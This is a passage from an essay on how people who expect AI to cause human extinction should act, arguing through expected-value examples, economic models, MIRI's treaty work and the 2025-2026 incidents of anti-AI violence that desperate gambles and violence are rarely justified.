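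One problem with general preparation is that almost any activity can pass for it. *Optimistic Assumptions, Longterm Planning, and “Cope”* describes players of puzzle and strategy games who spend a long time on whatever part of the problem they can make progress on, then find that it had nothing to do with winning. Someone who says they are preparing for an unknown stroke of luck should be able to name a few examples where their work would help, even if they expect the real one to be different.

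Clara sees a 1 percent chance of avoiding doom, and about nine tenths of that chance depends on a treaty, so she should work on the treaty if she trusts her figures. Someone who puts doom at 91.1 percent and whose hope lies mostly in an unknown flaw in the argument has no such obvious choice. The best way for that person to play to their outs may be to do much the same work as a colleague who puts doom at 20 percent.

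## Whether near-certain doom justifies desperate gambles

A card player who is almost sure to lose can attack with everything she has, because the worst result is losing a game she was already losing. Someone who puts AI doom at 99 percent might reason the same way about the real world, where a reckless plan could be a rushed attempt to build a safe superintelligence before anyone else, or an act of violence. The argument has four steps:

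1. If people carry on as they are, humanity will almost certainly be destroyed.
2. So if a reckless plan fails, humanity ends up where it was almost certainly going anyway.
3. The plan might work.
4. So people should try it.

Anyone who argues like this agrees with the fatalist that there is nothing to lose, but believes that action could still help. These beliefs are hard to combine. The fatalist thinks there is nothing to lose because no action can change the outcome, which also means that no gamble can help. If a gamble can help, then the outcome depends on what people do, and people can also make it worse.

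A gambler who claims that only this plan has any chance must be certain that every treaty and every line of research will fail, which is a much stronger claim than a 99 percent chance of catastrophe. The word "almost" in the second step stands for a 1 percent chance of survival, or 83 million expected lives.

### A gamble that works 3 percent of the time

Suppose a group can rush to build superintelligence with an untested alignment method. The method has a 3 percent chance of working, and if it fails, the system kills everyone. Whether the group should go ahead depends on humanity's chance of survival if it doesn't.

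| Doom without the gamble | Survival without it | Survival with it | Change in expected lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 3% | +166 million |
| 97% | 3% | 3% | 0 |
| 91.1% | 8.9% | 3% | −490 million |
| 20% | 80% | 3% | −6.4 billion |

The gamble triples the chance of survival if that chance is 1 percent. But the person who allowed for a one in ten chance that their argument for doom was flawed put survival at 8.9 percent, and the gamble cuts that by two thirds. Most of the 8.9 percent comes from cases where the argument is wrong and humanity would probably have been fine, and the gamble destroys humanity in nearly all of those cases.

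Overconfidence does more harm here than in any ordinary decision about AI risk. A foundation that overestimates the risk and buys vitamins instead of safety research still saves children, but a group that takes this gamble because of the same mistake kills everyone. The group doesn't have to be very wrong for this to happen. If there is more than about a 25 percent chance that the true probability of survival without the gamble is 8.9 percent rather than 1 percent, the average probability is above 3 percent, and the group should not take the gamble.

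The 3 percent is also an estimate, usually made by whoever thought of the plan. If the true figure is 0.5 percent, the gamble halves humanity's chance of survival even if p(doom) is 99 percent. In his 2022 post on dying with dignity, Yudkowsky wrote that a scheme in this field that seems at first to have a 40 percent chance of working has no chance in real life. That is probably too harsh, but someone who expects nearly every plan to fail should expect their own to fail too.

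Most gambles would leave some chance of survival if they failed. If failure only halved the remaining chance of survival, a gamble would have to work about 0.5 percent of the time to be worth taking when the probability of catastrophe is 99 percent, and about 4.7 percent of the time when it is 91.1 percent. The 3 percent gamble is therefore still worth taking at the higher estimate but not at the lower one.

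So a desperate gamble can still be justified. Someone whose estimate of catastrophe is still 99 percent after allowing for error, and who is right about the 3 percent, would improve humanity's chances by going ahead. But if each group decides for itself, the one that acts will tend to be the one that has misjudged the odds. Suppose ten groups could attempt a gamble that is a bad idea, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of mistaking it for a good one. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 65 percent.

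### Leaders who prolong losing wars

Political economists call a similar bet "gambling for resurrection". Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, built a mathematical model of a head of state who knows more than the public about a foreign intervention. The public can do little to punish a leader who loses a war beyond removing him from office. Once a defeat is bad enough to get him removed, a worse defeat brings no further punishment, so he may fight on in the hope of a victory that would keep him in office.

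Suppose a president will certainly lose office if he makes peace now. If he fights on, he has a 10 percent chance of winning and keeping his job, and a 90 percent chance of losing with 20,000 more dead. Fighting on can only improve his chance of staying in office, but his country loses an average of 18,000 more lives. The model explains why a leader might do this, but it doesn't measure how often leaders do.

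Similarly, a long prison sentence or a ruined reputation matters less to someone who expects everyone to be dead in ten years. But the gamble harms other people, and they have to live with that harm in exactly the cases where the forecast was wrong and humanity survives.

Leaders close to defeat can also have a sound reason to hold on. In Bueno de Mesquita's *Rebel Tactics* (2013), another mathematical model, nearly beaten rebel leaders keep fighting for longer than their short-term interests justify, especially when military conditions are volatile. They accept losses now because an organisation that survives can benefit if its luck changes. A pessimist about AI could similarly keep a research group or a diplomatic channel going through bad years. A gamble that ends everything if it fails gives up the chance to benefit from better conditions later.

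People are also drawn to gambles when they see themselves as losing. In a study published in 1979 by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, 92 percent of people given a hypothetical choice preferred an 80 percent chance of losing 4,000 to a certain loss of 3,000, although the gamble's average loss, 3,200, was larger. When the same sums were gains, 80 percent chose the certain 3,000, although the gamble was worth more on average.

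In 1981 Kahneman and Tversky asked people about a disease expected to kill 600. One programme would save 200 of them for certain, and the other had a one in three chance of saving all 600. 72 percent chose the certain programme. A second group saw the same two programmes described in terms of deaths, so that the first meant 400 people would die, and 78 percent chose the gamble. The questions were hypothetical and were not about extinction. Still, the results are a reason to be suspicious when a gamble seems attractive if the odds are described as "91.1 percent doom" and horrifying if they are described as "an 8.9 percent chance that everyone lives".

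### "The price point of failure"

In Yudkowsky's 2022 post, an imaginary reader keeps asking whether a desperate situation permits lying or worse. Yudkowsky replies, "My ethics aren't for sale at the price point of failure." He treats pessimism as a reason for restraint because he expects the unethical plan to fail like all the others, so anyone who carried it out would have done something terrible and died anyway.

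He also conceded that there might be something to argue about if breaking the rules would really save the world. His refusal therefore rests partly on his prediction that it wouldn't. Someone who had more faith in their own scheme but shared his pessimism about everything else could go ahead, unless they had a reason to refrain that didn't depend on the odds of success.

Even if doom is nearly certain, the harm a desperate gamble would do to people alive now counts against it. Most moral traditions hold that nobody may kill or maim bystanders just because the calculated benefits outweigh the harms, and the calculation here rests on guesses. Even someone who rejects that rule has to count the harm. If everyone is going to die in ten years, a person killed today loses those ten years, and loses far more if the forecast is wrong. The case for desperate gambles is incomplete without these harms.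 A commenter on Ladish's post about playing to your outs made a related point, noting that in card games the ugliest win is better than the best loss. Outside a game, an action that raises the chance of survival by 2 percentage points may be worth a great deal of suffering, while one that raises it by 0.02 points may not be.

Desperate acts also erode trust. Yudkowsky's imaginary reader suggests attracting money by exaggerating how much hope there is. Yudkowsky answers that if good people lie, nobody can rely on what they say, and they won't be able to work together when a real chance appears.

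By Clara's estimates, most of humanity's chance of survival comes from a treaty. If a violent act in the name of AI safety lowered the chance of a treaty from 1 percent to 0.99 percent, it would reduce humanity's chance of survival by about 90 in a million, or 750,000 expected lives. To make up for that, the act would need more than a 90-in-a-million chance of saving humanity by itself, and there is no plausible account of how a single attack on a person or a building could do so.

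In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), written after an attack on the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, Yudkowsky asks how certain parents must be that their child has terminal cancer before they start killing puppies. He answers that no level of certainty is enough, because killing puppies doesn't cure cancer. He argues that violence against AI companies would also fail, because a company would replace a lost executive and rivals would buy a ruined company's chips. Even shutting down 5 percent of AI research, he says, would only delay extinction slightly.

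One reader thought the puppy analogy missed the attacker's likely reasoning, that Altman is helping to cause the danger. The reader suggested comparing the attacker to someone who tries to stop his daughter's cancer from returning by killing smokers. That comparison describes the motive more fairly, but Yudkowsky's point about replacement still answers that reasoning.

Yudkowsky also claims that nonviolent movements achieve their aims more often, particularly in countries with working police. Readers disputed the strength of the evidence. One offered the American revolutionaries and the founders of the Soviet Union as counterexamples, but another replied that neither faced a state with working police. A reader who had reviewed the research on protests was 80 percent confident that violent ones don't work and 90 percent confident that peaceful ones do, but only 40 percent confident that violence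 backfires. A critic suspected that researchers are reluctant to publish the opposite result. The case that violence harms a cause is thus weaker than the case that it fails to help, but failing to help is enough reason to condemn an act that injures people.

He does support force by governments. Under the treaty he wants, countries would warn any state that built an illegal data centre, and would destroy the site with conventional weapons if diplomacy failed. He would apply this even to North Korea, which is believed to have about 50 nuclear bombs. He doubts that it would retaliate with them, but thinks that fear of a nuclear strike should not stop other countries from enforcing a ban that protects all life on Earth. Such force is predictable, and a government can avoid it by obeying the treaty. But a president who is 99 percent sure that the data centre would end humanity should accept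 a much larger risk of nuclear war than one who puts the danger at 1 percent, so an overconfident estimate is dangerous even when governments act lawfully.

### Are desperate plans simply bad plans?

Ladish wrote that playing to your outs doesn't justify crazy or violent plans, because most of them are "really dumb and unlikely to work". He was a little frustrated at having to say so, and compared it to advising people to stand up to bullies and then having to add that they shouldn't murder anyone.

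His answer is convincing about violence by individuals, but it has a gap as a reply to the nothing-to-lose argument in general. The commenter who had compared life with card games also noticed this gap. When every available plan has a tiny chance of success, most reckless plans can be bad while the most promising plan is still reckless. Ladish's observation is then only a warning about averages, though a useful one, because everybody with a reckless plan believes that theirs is the exception.

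Another commenter worried that doing damage is much easier than solving the problem. Aligning a superintelligence may require many people to get many things right, while one person can wreck a negotiation. Suppose each volunteer inspired to do sensible work raises humanity's chance of survival by one in a million, and each one inspired to do something disastrous lowers it by one in a thousand. A slogan that inspires 999 volunteers of the first kind and one of the second does slightly more harm than good.

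Ladish accepted the concern but thought that people drawn to destructive plans tend to carry them out badly. His example was Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. But even that attack killed more than a dozen people and injured thousands. A failed attack can also damage a movement's reputation as much as a successful one.

### Violence and threats in 2025 and 2026

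In November 2025 OpenAI told staff at its San Francisco headquarters to shelter in place. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that callers had told police a cofounder of Stop AI, a protest group, was threatening to murder people at the company's offices. During a dispute inside the group, the cofounder had reportedly suggested abandoning nonviolence. Stop AI says it removed him that year.

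The most serious case came on 10 April 2026, when somebody threw a petrol bomb at Altman's home and set fire to a gate. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested a 20-year-old man at OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly threatened to burn down the building. According to court papers quoted in *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026), he was carrying a document that discussed "our impending extinction". He has pleaded not guilty to charges including attempted murder. His lawyer says he was suffering from acute psychosis (*Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, ABC7 San Francisco, 2026).

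An essay on his blog comes close to the nothing-to-lose argument. In the extract in The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026), he writes that a few men have already chosen to build dangerous AI, and asks whether everyone else should lie back and let it happen. But if his lawyer is right about the psychosis, the essay may explain little about why he acted.

Other incidents had different or unclear motives. Gunfire hit Altman's home two days later, but authorities linked only the first attack to hatred of AI, according to Fortune (2026). Earlier in April, someone fired 13 shots at the home of an Indianapolis councillor and left a note opposing data centres, which residents had criticised for their use of water and power. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, studied that shooting and the petrol bombing. It saw a potential for terrorism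 but found no coordinated campaign, according to Exame's *O sentimento anti-IA pode se tornar uma nova fonte de terrorismo?* (2026). *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026) reports that police have also responded to several threats against employees of Anthropic and OpenAI. One man allegedly threatened employees' children over something he accused their employer of stealing.

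Groups that warn about extinction condemned the April attack at once. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, said that violence and intimidation had no place in the debate. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development, said the suspect had posted 34 messages on its public forum but had no role in the group. Moderators had warned him about one of the messages. Stop AI told Common Dreams that it does not condone "any violence whatsoever". When the suspect asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, Stop AI said yes, and he stopped posting.

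People disagree about whether warnings of doom share the blame for violence. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher and critic of these groups, told Goldman that apocalyptic language can radicalise anxious young followers even when it doesn't call for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, thought it wrong to blame violence on the existence of groups that want regulation or a pause, and warned that ignoring their concerns can feed resentment. A single case, in which the accused man's state of mind is disputed, is not enough evidence to settle the question.

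People who welcome AI can also make others feel hopeless. Experts cited by Combs (2026), in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*, think that describing AI's spread as inevitable can create desperation. PauseAI argues for keeping legal protest open to frightened people, warning that without peaceful channels some of them will act alone. One of Stop AI's leaders likewise told Goldman that nonviolent organising matters more after the attack because it gives people an alternative to violence.

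## How people with very high estimates behave

The conduct test is whether a person acts as though doom were inevitable. It is most informative when applied to people who gave up money, time or an earlier plan in order to prevent doom. MIRI is the natural first case because Yudkowsky and Soares both put the probability of doom above 95 percent.

### MIRI changes its plan

For most of its history MIRI did technical research on alignment. In December 2020 Soares conceded that its main research push had largely failed, and MIRI began looking for other plans. Yudkowsky published his post on dying with dignity in April 2022. MIRI stopped publishing its newsletter that July and did not resume for almost two years.

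When MIRI returned, it had a new strategy. It still thought researchers were very unlikely to solve alignment in time to prevent extinction. But after the release of ChatGPT, policymakers had started to discuss extinction, and MIRI saw "a glimmer of hope" that governments would act. During 2023 it put policy and public communication ahead of research. MIRI said its new objective was to persuade the major powers to shut down development of the most advanced AI worldwide. Its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) describes MIRI as having grown more pessimistic about alignment and more hopeful, "relatively speaking", about agreements between governments.

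A fatalist expects every plan to end the same way, and so has no reason to prefer one to another. MIRI, however, gave up a plan it thought was failing for one it thought had better prospects. Its leaders' estimates of doom stayed very high throughout, so they switched because they had changed their minds about how much difference each kind of work could make.

An organisation with staff and donors also has reasons to keep going regardless of what its leaders believe. Those reasons would explain why MIRI did not close, but not why it moved into politics. One reader who welcomed the change pointed out that MIRI had probably hired its staff for their technical knowledge, and that the new work might need quite different skills.

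### The book and the draft treaty

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. The book alone is weak evidence that they aren't fatalists, because a fatalist could also write one for money or out of a belief that people deserve to know what is going to kill them.

MIRI's draft treaty is harder to explain that way. The MIRI Technical Governance Team released it on 18 November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The main limits apply to the computation used to train an AI system, measured in FLOP (individual arithmetic operations).

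| Computation used in training | Rule under the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Coalition approves and monitors the training |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the treaty's upper limit. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train another one on that scale. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility. Since better algorithms can make AI more capable without more computation, the treaty also bans some research, and inspectors would rely on interviews and whistleblowers to detect it.

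Scher and colleagues explain why the United States and China both have to take part in a pause. If the United States paused alone, it might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If both countries paused but let the rest of the world continue, they might gain a couple of years.

According to Scher and colleagues, the treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but the political will for it does not yet exist. Clara holds a similar position: a treaty would remove most of the danger, but governments will probably not sign it. Scher and colleagues also list the treaty's drawbacks, including the loss of useful AI, the American lead and possibly some state secrets. The appendices describe what governments could do immediately and how they could build up to the full agreement in stages.

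They also argue repeatedly, for readers who don't share MIRI's estimates, that even a 10 percent chance of extinction would be unacceptable. A minister could therefore support the treaty while thinking that Yudkowsky's estimate is ten times too high. They would not need this argument if they only wanted to record their despair.

### What they said in 2026

Yudkowsky's *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, from April 2026, is far more hopeful than his 2022 post. Governments slowed the spread of nuclear weapons for decades without a world dictatorship, although he recalls that some people in the 1940s and 1950s thought only a world dictatorship could stop every country from building them. The piece ends with a call to save everyone, including Sam Altman.

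The nuclear precedent Yudkowsky cites shows that rivals can restrain a technology together, but a ban on superintelligence would have to work better. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, and humanity has survived that, whereas by his account a single superintelligence anywhere could be enough to kill everyone.

Yudkowsky also says that the sponsors of a proposed national ban on new data centres asked for his opinion, and he told them that a superintelligence in another country could kill people just as easily. They later added a ban on exporting the chips to countries without similar rules. He was amazed that his words had plausibly had any effect, and concluded that politicians are sometimes much more sensible than he had been led to believe. Someone who had given up on every government would have had no reason to advise them.

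In an interview published on 21 October 2026, Soares said of human extinction, "I don't think it's inevitable", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings, Fearing Technology Could Wipe Out Humanity*. He said he does everything he can to prevent it and called on governments to halt the training of general-purpose AI.

MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) reports that the organization's governance team published six papers in the first half of the year and that MIRI's leaders spoke at a business summit and on Fox News. In October MIRI updated a memo collecting signs that China is willing to cooperate on AI. It also gave away 1,000 electronic copies of the book "in celebration of still being alive and fighting".

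Yampolskiy's conduct is weaker evidence, because it has required less sacrifice. He teaches computer science at the University of Louisville, and his public work consists largely of interviews and debates that fit alongside an academic career. In 2024, Tangermann's *Researcher Estimates 99.9 Percent Chance AI Will Destroy Humankind* quoted him as saying that "the only way to win this game is not to play it". According to *Roman Yampolskiy Loses It With AI Expert*, he has also debated Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, who considers such forecasts unscientific and thinks companies use the fear of rogue machines to escape responsibility. Yampolskiy uses his interviews to advise against building superintelligence, whereas a fatalist might give them just for the pleasure of being right. In April 2026 he still thought that the United States and China could agree not to build it.

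### "A little less hard"

One of the reasons Yudkowsky gave in 2022 for trying "a little less hard" sounds like fatalism. He wrote that if the world was ending and he couldn't stop it, he could be kind to himself. He also wrote that he had partly burned himself out, and he relied partly on the logistic success curve, on which extra effort raises the probability of success only slightly when success is very unlikely. A pessimist can accept that argument about effort without being a fatalist.

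The remark is still poor evidence that he had given up. An exhausted person should rest whatever their p(doom), and working "a little less" means doing a lot of work. His later actions are better evidence. In a 2023 TIME magazine article, he called for an international ban, and he then worked on the book and the campaign for the treaty.

The origin of the phrase "We've given up hope, but not the fight" is less certain. Ryan Sean Adams, a host of the podcast Bankless, quoted it to Yudkowsky in a 2023 conversation and said he thought it came from an executive director at MIRI. Yudkowsky didn't dispute it, and *Transcript* records his answer as "what else is there to do?" He said people without good ideas should pursue their mediocre ones until the world ends.

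His answer is sound if a mediocre idea has some chance of working and requires little sacrifice, but it doesn't explain why someone should give up a career for one. Elsewhere in the conversation he came closer to functional fatalism. Asked what OpenAI should do, he listed several reforms, including more secrecy and less publicity, and predicted that OpenAI would still fail and the world would be destroyed, though with more dignity. He evidently saw nothing OpenAI could do then that would save anyone. A year later MIRI was recommending a course for governments that it thought could save people.

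### Why a pension says so little

Soares has a retirement account from his time at Google and hasn't paid into it for about ten years. This is partly because American workers can't contribute to a former employer's plan, and he left Google for MIRI in 2014, as Business Today notes. But he also said that he does not save for retirement now.

Someone who thinks a catastrophe is very likely can choose to spend rather than save without having given up. Suppose she can spend $1,000 today or invest it for 25 years at 5 percent a year above inflation, which would turn it into about $3,400. If there is only a 5 percent chance that she will be alive to spend it, the investment's expected value is about $170, and she should probably spend the money now.

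Anna, the fatalist, and Clara, who hopes for a treaty, both put the chance of survival at 1 percent. Each would expect to get back about $34, so they make the same pension decision. Even if Clara campaigned for the treaty and lowered p(doom) by 0.9 in a million, her expected return would rise by less than a cent. Her decision depends on how likely she is to live to retirement, and hardly at all on whether effort can help.

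A person can also skip a pension out of optimism about AI. Elon Musk has argued that AI and robots may produce such abundance that conventional retirement savings matter much less, IBTimes UK reports. How people use the money they don't save would be more revealing, because donating it to a campaign for a treaty is very different from spending it on holidays.

Not saving can still be a mistake. If a dollar in retirement is worth the same as a dollar now, investing is better when the chance of needing the money is above about 30 percent. But a person who reaches old age with no savings might value each dollar three times as much, which lowers the threshold to about 10 percent. If an employer also matches every dollar saved, the threshold falls to about 5 percent. The person whose estimate of doom fell from 99 to 91.1 percent, after she allowed for the chance that her argument was flawed, puts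 her chance of survival at 8.9 percent. She should therefore save and take the match, if surviving means reaching an ordinary old age.

### Going home

A researcher who expects the world to end in ten years might reasonably want to leave her job and spend those years with her family. The alignment researcher who told the story of the mother in the vault thought this was an awful plan. If a lucky discovery made alignment possible after all, nobody would be left to use it, because everyone qualified would have quit.

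He added that good plans for a world that is probably doomed look much like good plans for a hopeful one. In both, people should gather resources, learn skills and build effective organisations. He suggested listing the possible strokes of luck in order of probability and training researchers for what each would require. Training takes years, so it has to begin before anyone knows which discovery will come.

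The argument is stronger for a whole field than for one member. Humanity loses its chance of using a discovery if all the researchers leave, but if only one leaves, the others can probably still use it. Yet each of them could reason that way, and a researcher who leaves may also persuade her colleagues to follow. He did not want anyone to work from guilt or anxiety, and advised people who were already struggling not to push themselves harder. His objection to retreating does not apply to a researcher who moves to shorter hours and sees more of her children.

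Other writers worry about the opposite mistake, letting the risk take over one's life. In *You will be OK*, Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI, advises young readers to live mostly as if things will turn out well. He argues that a person who faces a probability X of doom that she can't control should concentrate on the remaining 1 − X. Americans and Russians did this during the Cold War, working and raising families under the threat of nuclear war. He applies the advice even to people whose job is to reduce the risk, since constant worry makes them worse at it.

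Barak thinks a good outcome is most likely, and a reader suspected that AI companies attract optimists. Another reader objected that people rightly plan for much smaller dangers. Most smokers never get lung cancer, for example, but the risk is still a good reason not to smoke. Barak replied that he had recommended sensible precautions wherever people have some control.

Barak's rule is harder to follow when the estimated probability of catastrophe is 99 percent. Someone who planned only for the other 1 percent would put money into a pension she almost certainly won't live to spend. Barak limits the rule to probabilities that are not too close to 100 percent. His advice not to worry applies at any estimate, because worrying does not lower the risk.

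Another writer gave similar advice, arguing that the risk is small. He took an expert's estimate of 10 percent this century and divided it by five because long-range forecasts are unreliable. The result was 2 percent, about twice an American's lifetime chance of dying in a car crash. He told readers not to give up on having children, and to put a little money in their pensions. A reader pointed out that his argument is a reason to doubt high estimates and gives no guidance to someone who still holds one. Such a person might start by considering the choices that are hardest to undo. A student who leaves university or runs up large debts because they expect the world to end will be much worse off if it doesn't.

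### Do bleak messages make people give up?

When MIRI announced its new strategy, one commenter predicted that it would win little political influence but would put people off technical research. The same worry applies to anyone who says publicly that survival is very unlikely. If the commenter is right, such pessimism can make catastrophe more likely. One of the questions listed for the Clearer Thinking podcast's interview with MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, is whether resignation is itself part of the danger.

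The closest large experiment is about climate change. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (2024), Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues tested 11 short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One presented facts about climate change in a gloomy style meant to arouse negative emotions. Others asked people to do something, such as write a letter to a member of a future generation. The researchers then measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies and willingness to share information on social media. They also gave people a tedious number-screening task and paid for real trees in return for completed work.

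The gloomy message increased sharing more than any other, by 12.1 percent, but people who read it planted fewer trees. None of the 11 interventions increased tree planting, and the gloomy message was one of several that reduced it. The results suggest that a frightening message can spread widely without getting people to do more work, which would be a problem for a movement that needs researchers and negotiators.

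The study differs from the AI case in several ways. Participants read about serious harm, but nobody told them that the chance of avoiding it was 1 percent. Their task took minutes, while a campaigner or researcher is deciding how to spend years of work. Climate change also gets worse gradually, so each tree helps a little, whereas people who expect AI to kill everyone think that partial success may save nobody. This could make bleak odds more discouraging for AI than for climate. But people who choose to study AI risk may respond to bad news quite differently from a broad sample of the public.

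Some evidence about messages on AI itself exists, but it concerns awareness. A member of the Existential Risk Observatory, which studies how to communicate existential risks, wrote that Yudkowsky's TIME article did well when the group measured its effect. MIRI now wants the public to raise awareness. Whether the article led any researcher to quit is a separate question.

### The people nobody hears from

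Yudkowsky, Soares and Yampolskiy are a biased sample of very pessimistic people, because those who conclude that nothing can be done have little reason to write books, draft treaties or answer journalists' questions. Suppose 1,000 people put the probability of doom above 90 percent, and 800 of them give up and take other jobs. Of the 200 who keep working on the problem, 20 become well known. A reporter who interviews those 20 will find that all of them are still working on it, although four fifths of the original group gave up.

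The famous cases therefore show that a person can hold a very high estimate and still work hard to prevent doom, but not how common that is. They also can't show that pessimism leads to effort, because people already devoted to the problem are the most likely to study it long enough to form an extreme view.

Following people over time would give better evidence. The organisers of an AI safety training course could record each student's p(doom) and how much difference the student thinks more work could make, then check what they were all doing five years later. If students at 95 percent left the field no more often than students at 20 percent, the fear that high estimates produce fatalists would look exaggerated. If they left more often, their views on how much more work could help would help explain why. Students who had expected their work to make little difference may have judged correctly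 that their time was better spent elsewhere, while those who had expected it to matter a great deal and left anyway would look more like fatalists.
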